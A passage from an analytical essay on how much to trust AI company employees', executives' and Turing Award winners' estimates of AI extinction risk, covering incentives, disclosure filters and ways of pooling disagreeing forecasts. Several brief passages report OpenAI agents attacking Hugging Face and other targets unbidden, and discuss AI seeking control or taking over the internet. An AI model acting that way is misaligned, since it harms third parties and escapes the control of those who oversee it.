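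If he is right, people may become more worried as they learn more, and outsiders should take the worry more seriously. But the same pattern could arise without anyone changing their mind, if early joiners were more worried from the start and now hold more of the senior jobs. Suppose that 60% of early joiners are very worried, whatever their rank, compared with 20% of later joiners. If early joiners make up 80% of senior staff and 10% of junior staff, then 52% of senior staff and 24% of junior staff will be very worried.

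Marks gave no figures, and he knows some colleagues much better than others. Public statements can't settle the matter, particularly if Coxon is right that senior people choose milder words for the press. For a proper test, an outside organisation would survey all staff anonymously, asking each person for the probability of the same outcome over the same period. It would have to record rank, year of joining, team and shareholding, so that an analyst could compare senior and junior people who joined at the same time, and it should report how many people refused to answer. Repeating the survey each year with the same people, including those who leave, would show whether individuals become more worried as they are promoted or whether worried people are more likely to stay.

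### A letter without probabilities

More people have expressed concern by signing letters than by stating a probability. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,300 signatories by September, according to International Business Times.

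The letter is good evidence that concern extends well beyond a few people who resigned, but poor evidence of how likely the signatories think extinction is. It gives no individual probabilities, and people with very different estimates could sign it, just as they could resign. Some may mainly fear unemployment or cyberattacks. Signing alongside a thousand colleagues also takes less courage than posting a probability on one's own. To estimate how common the concern is, a reader would need to know how many employees the organisers asked and how many declined.

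### What outsiders get to hear

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit terms gave departing employees a strong financial reason to stay quiet. That month the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked people who left to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

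His refusal is stronger evidence that he wanted to be free to speak than that he held any particular probability. Soon afterwards, he told the New York Times that there was a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity, which is a broader outcome than extinction.

After Piper's report, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless the obligation was mutual. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement clauses to suppress warnings about risk, to create an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. All four signatories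 who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

Anthropic says its current policy is not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Hubinger and Marks both spoke publicly under their own names. Coxon claimed that Anthropic's staff are more alarmed than staff at other companies. Outsiders may also hear more alarm from them because they are freer to express it.

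Employees who are free to criticise their company may still be barred from revealing confidential information. *A Right to Warn* says that broad confidentiality agreements kept its signatories from explaining their concerns to anyone outside the company, and that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, when many of the dangers they feared were legal. If an employee can publish a conclusion but not the test results behind it, outsiders get only a number. Some concerns are raised only through internal channels. Anthropic has several, including an anonymous one, and outsiders can't count the concerns raised there.

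These filters can distort the public sample in either direction. Imagine a company with 1,000 employees, of whom 300 put extinction at 20% and 700 put it at 1%, for an average of 6.7%. If 5% of the worried employees and 1% of the others give their figures in public, outsiders hear from 15 worried people and 7 unworried ones, whose figures average about 14%. If the company punishes criticism, and only one worried employee speaks while the same seven colleagues still say 1%, the public average falls to about 3%, although nobody at the company has changed their mind. In both cases, at least 285 of the 300 worried employees say nothing in public.

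OpenAI's old terms probably made people less likely to speak. Under looser rules, the figures that employees volunteer are more likely to exceed the average among their colleagues, because people who think the risk is tiny have little reason to say so. The number of worried people is still easy to underestimate. The July letter had 1,300 signatures, while NDTV named five researchers who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind since 2024. One of the five, Alex Turner, left after Google DeepMind signed a deal with the Pentagon.

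## Chief executives who warn about their own product: Dario Amodei and others

A chief executive needs no permission to talk about extinction, but has more money at stake in the public's reaction than almost any employee. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed, as NDTV recalls, that the risk of extinction from AI should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no probabilities at the time, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI that year, have each given several.

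### Amodei's and Musk's figures

Amodei's figures cover more than extinction. In July 2023 he told an interviewer that he guessed things would go really well, but he saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" (Fortune, 2023). Later that year, on the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show*, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10 to 25%. That estimate included harm from people and governments misusing AI, so a war that AI helped to start could count even if billions of people survived it.

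Amodei gave his 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" at a conference in September 2025, when the interviewer asked for his p(doom). He said he hated the term, and put the chance of things going "really, really well" at 75%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The two numbers add up to 100%, leaving no room for a mixed result, so he was probably speaking loosely. NDTV attaches the 2023 range to the 2025 wording. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 he warned of a "real danger" of civilisation-scale damage, which is again broader than extinction.

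By September 2026, Amodei no longer liked to give a single number. He told CNN that he used to talk in "unconditional probabilities" because it was easy, but that a 10% chance "sounds like it's a roll of the dice" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Could AI kill humans?*). He now preferred to say that the risk is very low if the industry takes the right path and could be well above 10% if it takes the wrong one. He made the same point two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

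A risk that depends on the path still implies an overall probability:

P(bad) = P(right path) × P(bad | right path) + P(wrong path) × P(bad | wrong path)

Suppose the chance of disaster is 2% on the right path and 40% on the wrong one. Someone who puts the overall risk at 10% must then think the right path is about 79% likely. A listener who accepts the 2% and 40% figures but gives the right path only a 30% chance should put the overall risk at about 29%. Amodei now explains more of his reasoning, but he doesn't say how likely he thinks companies and governments are to cooperate.

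Musk's number has barely moved since 2024, while the outcome attached to it has changed:

- In March 2024, at the Abundance Summit, he gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI would end humanity, according to Windows Central.
- In October 2024, at an investment conference in Riyadh, he gave 10 to 20% for AI that "goes bad", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI*.
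- In July 2026 he told The Economist that the chance of a severe outcome was still 10 to 20%. International Business Times UK's *Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years* covered this under a headline about "annihilation".
- In September 2026 Senator Ted Cruz said Musk had told him there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI destroying humanity, over five to ten years, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026).
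- Later that month Musk told China Media Group that a good outcome was about 90% likely and a bad one 10%, Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026) reported.

AI going bad should be more likely than human extinction, because AI could go bad in many ways that leave survivors. Yet Musk gives the same range for both. His estimate has also stayed the same through more than two years of rapid change in AI. The good and bad news may have cancelled out, but he may just be repeating a stock answer, which would be very little evidence about the current state of alignment research.

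Other executives avoid numbers. According to Axios, Google's Sundar Pichai said in 2025 that he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios but that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high".

### Advertising, distraction and regulatory capture

Critics have suggested several ways a company could profit from frightening people. One is that the warnings advertise the product's power. Richard Seymour makes this case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), borrowing the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who uses it for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour reasons that investors will think a machine that could wipe out humanity is worth an enormous share of society's resources. Brian Merchant had made a similar argument about OpenAI in the Los Angeles Times, writing that a company selling fearsome power need not worry about scaring off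 customers. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes the passage.

After Hubinger's post, Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", since Anthropic and OpenAI were both approaching public listings. According to International Business Times, she also pleaded with investors not to put money into a company with such values. If many investors had reacted as she did, the messaging would have failed as marketing.

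If the warnings are advertising, they should get stronger before a share sale and weaker when fear starts to drive customers away. A sincerely worried executive can be expected to also give warnings when there is nothing to sell.

Seymour also charges that talk of extinction distracts people from damage AI is already doing. Parmy Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, also thinks it more sensible to worry about cybersecurity, privacy and human agency than about an event whose probability and path are so uncertain. She doesn't claim that companies talk about extinction as a deliberate diversion. Companies that did so would say a lot about extinction and little about present harms.

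Amodei doesn't fit that pattern well. He has predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Axios reported that in 2025 Anthropic published data suggesting that AI could widen existing inequalities. The public doesn't seem distracted either. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, reports that after Coxon's resignation the pollster David Shor found that 80% of voters expected widespread job losses from AI and that interest in AI had risen sharply. But a warning about jobs also advertises a powerful product. A stricter test would be how often executives bring up harms that only embarrass the company, such as training models on books without permission.

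The most popular of these explanations is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials meant to regulate it. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, made this charge to the Australian Financial Review in October 2023. He said some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source AI. Ng invests in AI start-ups, so he has an interest in this too.

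Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) updated the charge after Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked companies to slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices. Audits are a fixed cost. A $10 million audit would be 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half for a start-up that takes in $20 million. The cost of legal liability grows with the harm a product does. Townhall thought it telling that Amodei had asked for audits but not mentioned product liability. It also quoted David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, who said that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR has nevertheless publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, including the survey of 16 staff.

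An executive seeking regulatory capture should back rules that hurt rivals more than his own company and resist the rest. Amodei's November proposals partly fit this pattern. He wants the law to cover only companies at the frontier, to leave them liable for damages, and to let individual states go further, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa*. Regulators could also block a company from training or releasing a model. Someone trying to shut out start-ups would be unlikely to exempt them, though Amodei had had ten weeks to read his critics and may have added the exemption in response. Other parts of the plan suit Anthropic. A company about to reach the frontier would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor, and the export controls on chips that Amodei supports hold back Chinese rivals.

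Amodei has denied the broader accusation that he wants to control the whole industry. Fortune (2025), which attributed the accusation to people like Jensen Huang, reported that Amodei called it an "outrageous lie." The denial is almost worthless as evidence, since he would have made it whether or not the accusation was true. Huang had a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown, because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI developers buy.

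### Scott Alexander's reply

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander called all of these explanations "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argued that AI company leaders were afraid of AI before they had companies, that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

Of these chief executives, Amodei has the strongest evidence that his concern about AI predates his company. A transcript shows that on 27 October 2013, more than seven years before Anthropic was founded, he joined a strategy discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. He did not yet work in technology. This is consistent with his own account, in which he joined the field in 2014 and was working on AI's risks by 2016. Taking part shows that he thought the danger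 worth his time, but not how probable he thought it.

In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, then a nonprofit, Amodei told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he worked mainly on safety. He feared an arms race in which companies neglected it, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. That year he hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. In a New Yorker account that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, couldn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors. Amodei was therefore looking for ways to get rivals to coordinate nine years before his essays on pacing.

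Musk's fear is also older than his AI companies. International Business Times UK notes that he compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, a year before he co-founded OpenAI. Seymour acknowledges that people in technology have made such claims for years, and he believes that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say.

Nobody in 2013 could have invented the danger to sell a product that didn't exist. But someone can hold a belief for years and publicise it only when it becomes useful, so the early dates don't explain why the warnings became so loud in September 2026. Anthropic was then two months from its listing, which fits the explanation that the warnings were advertising. But OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Amodei gave that attack and the accelerating pace of AI research as his reasons for speaking. The timing is therefore consistent with both sincere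 worry and a commercial motive.

Alexander's claim about outside experts needs more correction. He says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, although he has just mentioned that Hinton left Google in 2023. Hinton had worked there for a decade and became alarmed while still an employee, so he is better described as a former insider. Paul Christiano and several of Alexander's other examples also used to work at AI companies. Bengio is a better example, as are the mostly academic researchers in a survey Alexander cites, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. They show that people who aren't paid by an AI company can also be worried, but showing that outsiders are just as worried would require a comparison with company employees who answered the same question.

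It is harder to judge whether the plot would be stupid. Fear of AI brings lawsuits, hostile voters and strict laws, and a company can advertise the power of its AI more safely by publishing test results. Townhall itself cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's filing would list a backlash against AI as a risk to the business. But on 30 November, when Amodei published his second essay and announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading can't show why people bought the shares, but it weakens the argument that warnings must be bad for business. Even if the plot were stupid, that wouldn't rule it out, because companies sometimes follow bad plans.

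thezvi points to another sign that the fear isn't a campaign. He says AI companies, Anthropic in particular, discourage current employees from discussing extinction, when a company that wanted to spread fear would encourage them. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Hubinger and Marks both spoke publicly, and companies with something to sell often leave the talking to the chief executive.

### Sincere people whose beliefs suit the company

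Alexander's reply is a good argument against a deliberate plot, but a weaker one against the possibility that companies and investors choose, promote and fund people whose sincere beliefs happen to be useful. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* accepts that most people who warn about AI are sincere, but still criticises them.

People who think the risk from AI is negligible see no need for a safety-focused developer like Anthropic, and people who think disaster is nearly certain won't build the technology at all. The people who start such a company believe that AI is dangerous and that a careful developer can make it much less so. Seymour describes the resulting justification, that if conscientious people don't build AI, worse people will.

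Suppose only people who put the risk between 5% and 50% start such companies, and that 40% of potential founders would fall in this range if the danger were large and 30% if it were not. The fact that someone has founded one then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.3, or about 1.33, which would raise a hearer's probability that the danger is large from 10% to about 13%. Learning afterwards that the founder's estimate lies between 5% and 50% adds nothing, because every such founder's estimate does. So even if Amodei is completely honest about his 25%, it could give the hearer very little new information.

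Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of particular responsible practices, so he works with people who already share much of his outlook. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes employees of the leading AI developers as "a highly idiosyncratic crowd" convinced of AI's unique importance, and expects many to spend their gains from the coming share sales on politics. As they fund more groups that share their concerns, the public will hear more warnings even if nobody has learned anything new about AI.

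Some of this funding already connects Anthropic to people who look independent of it. Townhall reports that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's posts belonged to people whose groups receive money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs the giving of Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn. The foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor, gave Coxon a scholarship in 2022. This doesn't prove that the investors are paying for publicity. Tallinn was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so he may have invested in the company and supported its critics for the same reason. But because of these ties, warnings from Anthropic's executives and from these groups are not fully independent of each other.

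### What drug trials suggest about warnings and reassurances

Medicine has much better data on what happens when a company pays for research into its own product. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. They pooled 75 papers that each compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies found the product effective 1.27 times as often and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. A ratio of 1.34 means that if 60% of independent studies favour a product, about 80% of sponsored ones will.

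Standard checks of the studies' methods did not explain the difference. Companies can influence results in ways those checks may miss, such as by choosing a weak drug for comparison. Only four papers had usable figures on side effects, the closest parallel to AI safety. The ratio was 1.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is too wide to show whether sponsorship made findings about harm more or less favourable.

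The bias mostly favours the sponsor because a manufacturer earns money when doctors believe its product works and is safe enough to prescribe. AI companies also need customers and regulators to believe their products are safe enough to use. If this comparison holds, people should expect AI companies to play down danger, and should discount their reassurances more heavily than their warnings. Amodei told CBS News (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026) that "For too long the industry lied" about AI's risks, though the accusation also flatters his own company, which presents itself as more honest than its rivals.

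The parallel fails if fear helps sell AI, because side effects never help sell medicine. A closer comparison may be a drug company that exaggerates a disease to sell the cure. Its claims about the disease would be suspect as well as its claims about the drug. Amodei warns about carelessly built AI and offers careful development as the remedy, writing of the risks that "we can make them very small" with the right choices. thezvi observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier while setting an example on safety.

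A hearer should therefore discount Amodei's warning about the industry only moderately, because it could drive customers away from Anthropic or attract them, which leaves the direction of any bias uncertain. His assurance that a careful company can make the danger very small deserves a heavier discount, because Anthropic needs investors, recruits and governments to believe it. So do reassurances from executives and investors who would lose money if governments slowed AI down. Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, also has a financial interest, since he now runs an AI company.

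### Motive and argument

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. As Goble (2026) writes in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, "A real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist." A motive is a good reason to give someone's word less weight, because the listener is relying on that person's honesty and judgement, but it doesn't refute an argument whose steps the listener can check. If a mechanic on commission shows a driver that her brake pads are thinner than the legal limit, his commission no longer matters.

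Amodei's September essay mixes claims that readers can check with claims that they mostly can't. He describes how OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. METR investigated that incident, so readers don't need to trust him about it. He then argues that a similar group of more capable agents could cause catastrophic damage. Anyone can examine that reasoning, for example by asking whether defences would improve as quickly as the agents did. But he also estimates that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. Few readers could test that forecast, so his interests matter more there. They matter a little even for the checkable claims, since a writer with a stake may leave out inconvenient facts. Reading a good critic with opposing interests partly remedies this.

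Seymour also makes an argument that does not depend on what Anthropic hopes to gain by talking about extinction. He says that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has, and that people who fear a superintelligence mistake a pattern in its behaviour for a cause. If he is right, one of the main routes to extinction becomes much less likely. An opponent could reply, also without appealing to anyone's motives, that a chess program beats human opponents without wanting anything, so an AI system might do great harm without wanting to.

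The executives' numbers are more open to question on grounds of affiliation. Amodei gave his 25% on a conference stage in answer to a question, and Musk, as Windows Central noted, didn't explain how he arrived at his. Without published reasoning, a listener has only the speaker's word to go on, so asking what might have influenced it is not a fallacy.

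## Three Turing Award winners who disagree: Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for the work on neural networks that underlies most modern AI. Hinton has put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20%, Bengio has put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20%, and LeCun's figure is below 0.01%. They have similar training but have had very different employers, so comparing them might show how employers affect estimates. A harder problem is deciding what to believe when people with the same credentials differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

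### Whether the estimates moved with the jobs

Hinton worked at Google from 2013 to 2023, according to *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025). In March 2023, while he was still there, a CBS interviewer asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. He laughed and said the chance was somewhere between 0 and 100%, then added that it was "not inconceivable", according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. About five weeks later he announced his departure, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. The interview gives no figure to compare with his later ones, so we can't tell from it whether leaving Google changed his views as well as what he was willing to say.

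Hinton's range has hardly changed since 2024, but the outcome and period it covers have. In December 2024 he gave a 10 to 20% chance of extinction within three decades. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) presented this as a more pessimistic forecast, but he had given the same range in June. In 2025 he gave a 10 to 20% chance of AI taking over and, according to TechSpot, called it "just a wild guess". Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports his estimate as a 20% chance of catastrophic outcomes within 20 years.

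On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% seemed a reasonable guess at the chance of AI killing everyone and that 1% would be silly, but that nobody knew how to calculate it, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). The presenter was surprised that he broadly agreed with a warning of more than 10% within ten years. The article credits that figure to Coxon, but it was Hubinger's. Hinton also said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or fewer. The same percentage over a shorter period means a higher risk per year. A 15% chance spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.5% a year, while 10% over ten years is about 1%. By this rough measure, Hinton's estimate doubled between 2024 and 2026, after he had left Google.

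In November 2026 Hinton gave humanity an 80 to 90% chance of survival, according to Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt*, which matches his usual estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of extinction. Later that month he told Channel 4 News, without giving a number, that there was a "significant chance" of a superintelligent AI turning against humanity, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported.

Bengio's figure dates from July 2023, when he was a professor at the University of Montreal and headed Mila, the AI institute he had founded. He said he had arrived at "around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". His inputs included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn on humanity at scale. Those two numbers multiply to more than 25%, so he must have allowed for something else as well. His "catastrophic"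 outcomes include attacks by people and disasters with survivors, so 20% is too high to use as his probability of extinction.

In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build trustworthy AI. In September 2026 it won C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. He now has an institutional reason to want governments to worry, but that can't explain a figure he gave two years before LawZero existed. He gave AFP no new number that September, and described the destruction of humanity as "an extreme" among the possible results. He was still warning of danger in late November, according to the headline of CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

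LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to set up its AI laboratory. He left at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs. His figure of less than 0.01% goes back at least to April 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, and he has called extinction by AI less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. Lists of P(doom) figures still carried that number in late 2026, and LeCun still says he isn't worried. But his new company also develops AI, so he still had a commercial interest in it after leaving Meta. Even a constant estimate would therefore be little evidence of whether a salary had influenced it.

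None of the three gave comparable figures before and after changing jobs, so we can't tell from their careers how much an employer affects a researcher's estimate. But Hinton was already uneasy when he left Google, and Bengio was already alarmed when he founded LawZero, a safety organisation, which suggests that their opinions influenced their choice of job. Bengio's role at LawZero is therefore not a separate reason to distrust his 2023 estimate.

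### Hinton's two numbers

Hinton gave his most informative answer in a recorded question session with METR, published in June 2024. About 38 minutes in, he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but he didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. He said a plausible figure that took into account "the opinions of everybody I know" was "sort of 10 to 20%".

Two published transcriptions agree on the first figure, and both add in brackets that he meant the existential threat. One of them, in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, leaves out the second figure. That page is on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues superintelligence would kill everyone. The full passage shows that Hinton regards the lower range as the more plausible answer once he treats other people's views as evidence. Someone who read only the shortened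 quotation might conclude that he hides his real opinion when he gives his usual 10 to 20%.

Hinton's figure above 50% is his independent impression, so it is the one to use when averaging his view with those of other experts. For someone relying on Hinton alone, 10 to 20% is the better figure because it draws on more people's thinking.

An invented example shows how much the wrong choice can change an average. Suppose three researchers have independent impressions of 50%, 20% and 0.01%, which average 23.3%. The first, out of respect for her colleagues, reports that average instead of her 50%, while the other two report their original figures. Everyone has been honest and calculated correctly, but a newspaper that averages the three public figures gets 14.4%, because it counts her colleagues' impressions twice, once in their own figures and again in hers. Her impression gets a ninth of the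 weight instead of a third, and each colleague's gets four ninths.

A listener also can't tell whose opinions went into an adjusted figure, or whether the speaker remembered them correctly. Earlier in the METR session, Hinton said that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident of disaster. *If Anyone Builds It* denies this and calls that "an insane degree of confidence". The mistake may have barely affected Hinton's range of 10 to 20%, but someone who heard only the range couldn't correct for it.

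### When equally qualified people disagree

Hinton's adjustment resembles one side's advice in a long philosophical debate about disagreement between peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who have been equally reliable at splitting restaurant bills in their heads. This time, one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own.

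Adam Elga defends the same position, known as the equal-weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He asks each person to estimate, before working on the problem, how likely they are to be right if the two of them end up disagreeing. If the answer is 50%, an actual disagreement gives them no reason to raise that estimate, since each will find their own reasoning convincing.

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view gives too much weight to opinions and too little to the reasons for them. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 10%. One expert weighs it correctly and says 10%, while an equally qualified colleague makes a mistake and says 70%. Under the equal-weight view, both should move to 40%, although only one reasoned badly. Kelly argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that the disagreement alone doesn't oblige the first expert to move. He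 later accepted that a peer's dissent is some evidence of error, but still held that the original evidence counts, so the expert who read it correctly should move less. Defenders of equal weight reply that she can't know that she is the one who read it correctly.

If Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are peers, the equal-weight view requires each of them to change his estimate a lot, and Hinton says he did. If LeCun gave even a one in a hundred chance that Hinton's 15% is right, his own figure would have to be at least 0.15%, which is 15 times his stated maximum. So either LeCun was giving his independent impression or he thinks Hinton's opinion deserves practically no weight. Kelly's view allows him to dismiss Hinton's opinion in this way, provided that his reasons are good enough.

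Hinton's main reason for concern is that AI systems which can set their own subgoals will soon discover that control is useful for almost any goal, as he said in a discussion reported by MIT Sloan. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 article that the urge to dominate is a product of evolution, and that a machine won't have it unless people build it in. They disagree about whether seeking control requires a separate drive or follows from pursuing any ambitious goal. A reader can understand that dispute without knowing how to train a network.

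Bengio told CTV News that the events of summer 2026 showed AI systems with goals "that go against the intentions of the companies", according to Yeni Şafak's *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat*. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had meant to give them an urge to attack other companies, which fits Hinton's argument better than LeCun's. But a system can break into a company without being able to defeat human resistance and kill everyone, and different views about whether AI could do that may explain much of the gap between 0.01% and 15%.

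Elga himself doubts that equal weight applies neatly to disputes like this one. He points out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so neither has much reason to consider the other equally reliable. Hinton thinks that language models understand what they are saying, and LeCun thinks that such models cannot reach human-level intelligence, so each can regard the other as a poor judge of AI in general. A reader with no opinion on those questions can't dismiss either man on the same grounds. Giving the three scientists equal weight is therefore a more natural starting point for that reader than for the scientists, as long as all three have expertise in the question.

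### Whether inventing neural networks makes someone an expert on extinction

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the Turing Award for finding ways to make machines learn. If that skill also made people reliable judges of extinction risk, its most distinguished practitioners should give fairly similar answers. These three disagree so widely that at least one of them must be misjudging the evidence badly, and their shared award doesn't help us tell which.

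Their forecasts about AI's abilities, a subject much closer to their speciality, have been mixed. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He has since admitted he was wrong. In January 2022 LeCun said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the following year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. Hinton had overestimated AI and LeCun had underestimated it, and each man's critics say he makes the same mistake about its danger. Two errors are far too few to measure anyone's calibration, but they are a reason not to assume that eminent inventors can predict what their inventions will do.

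Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, went much further in September 2026, saying of Hinton that "all of his predictions have been wrong" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). That isn't true. Hinton insisted for decades that neural networks would work, when most of his field had given up on them, and Nvidia made much of its fortune because he was right.

Huang made a better point when he said, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026). Hinton largely accepts this. He told The Guardian in October that he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison explains why a 10% risk would matter, but it isn't evidence that the risk is 10%. In Vienna he placed himself between people who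 put the chance of extinction at zero and those who put it at 99%, according to news.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*. He said his figure meant that extinction was a serious possibility and that we would probably be fine if we did the right things. A listener should therefore take "10 to 20%" to mean roughly "well above negligible and well below 50%", and shouldn't read much into the difference between 10% and 15%.

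Huang's own claim that there is virtually no chance of extinction by 2030 is no more scientific, though it covers a much shorter period. Hinton replied on CNN that nobody can calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed. But if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to see how Hinton can call 1% silly. He could answer that ignorance is a reason to avoid confident figures such as 1%, or LeCun's, which is at least a hundred times lower.

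The scientists' opinions deserve the most weight on questions about machine learning, such as whether present training methods can control a system's goals. Kronen Zeitung's *KI-Pionier* (2026) reports in its headline Hinton's expectation that superintelligence may be about ten years away. His knowledge is relevant to that estimate, but his radiology forecast is a reason to be cautious about his dates. A Turing Award, like Hubinger's job, adds little to a researcher's authority on whether superintelligence could be contained or whether humans would survive it.

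### Combining the three estimates

A reader who still wants one number can pool the estimates, or combine them by a rule. This example uses 15% for Hinton (the middle of his range), 20% for Bengio, and 0.01% for LeCun (the top of his range). It treats all three as independent impressions of the same outcome, which they are not, so the result shows how the rules behave but doesn't estimate the real risk.

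The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean:

(0.15 + 0.20 + 0.0001) / 3 ≈ 0.117, or 11.7%

Another is the geometric mean of the odds. It converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root, and converts the result back into a probability:

(0.1765 × 0.25 × 0.0001)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0164, or a probability of about 1.6%

The same three opinions thus give answers that differ by a factor of seven. The second rule is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds, which are about −1.7 for Hinton, −1.4 for Bengio and −9.2 for LeCun. On that scale Hinton and Bengio are neighbours and LeCun is very far away, so he drags the average down to −4.1. Changing only his figure shows how much depends on it:

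| LeCun's figure | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| 0.1% | 11.7% | 3.4% |
| 0.01% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.001% | 11.7% | 0.8% |
| 0 | 11.7% | 0 |

Under the second rule, a single answer of zero determines the pooled result, whatever the others answer. LeCun said "less than 0.01%", so his figure could belong in any of the last three rows or between them. The pooled result depends heavily on how far below 0.01% his figure is, which he never specified.

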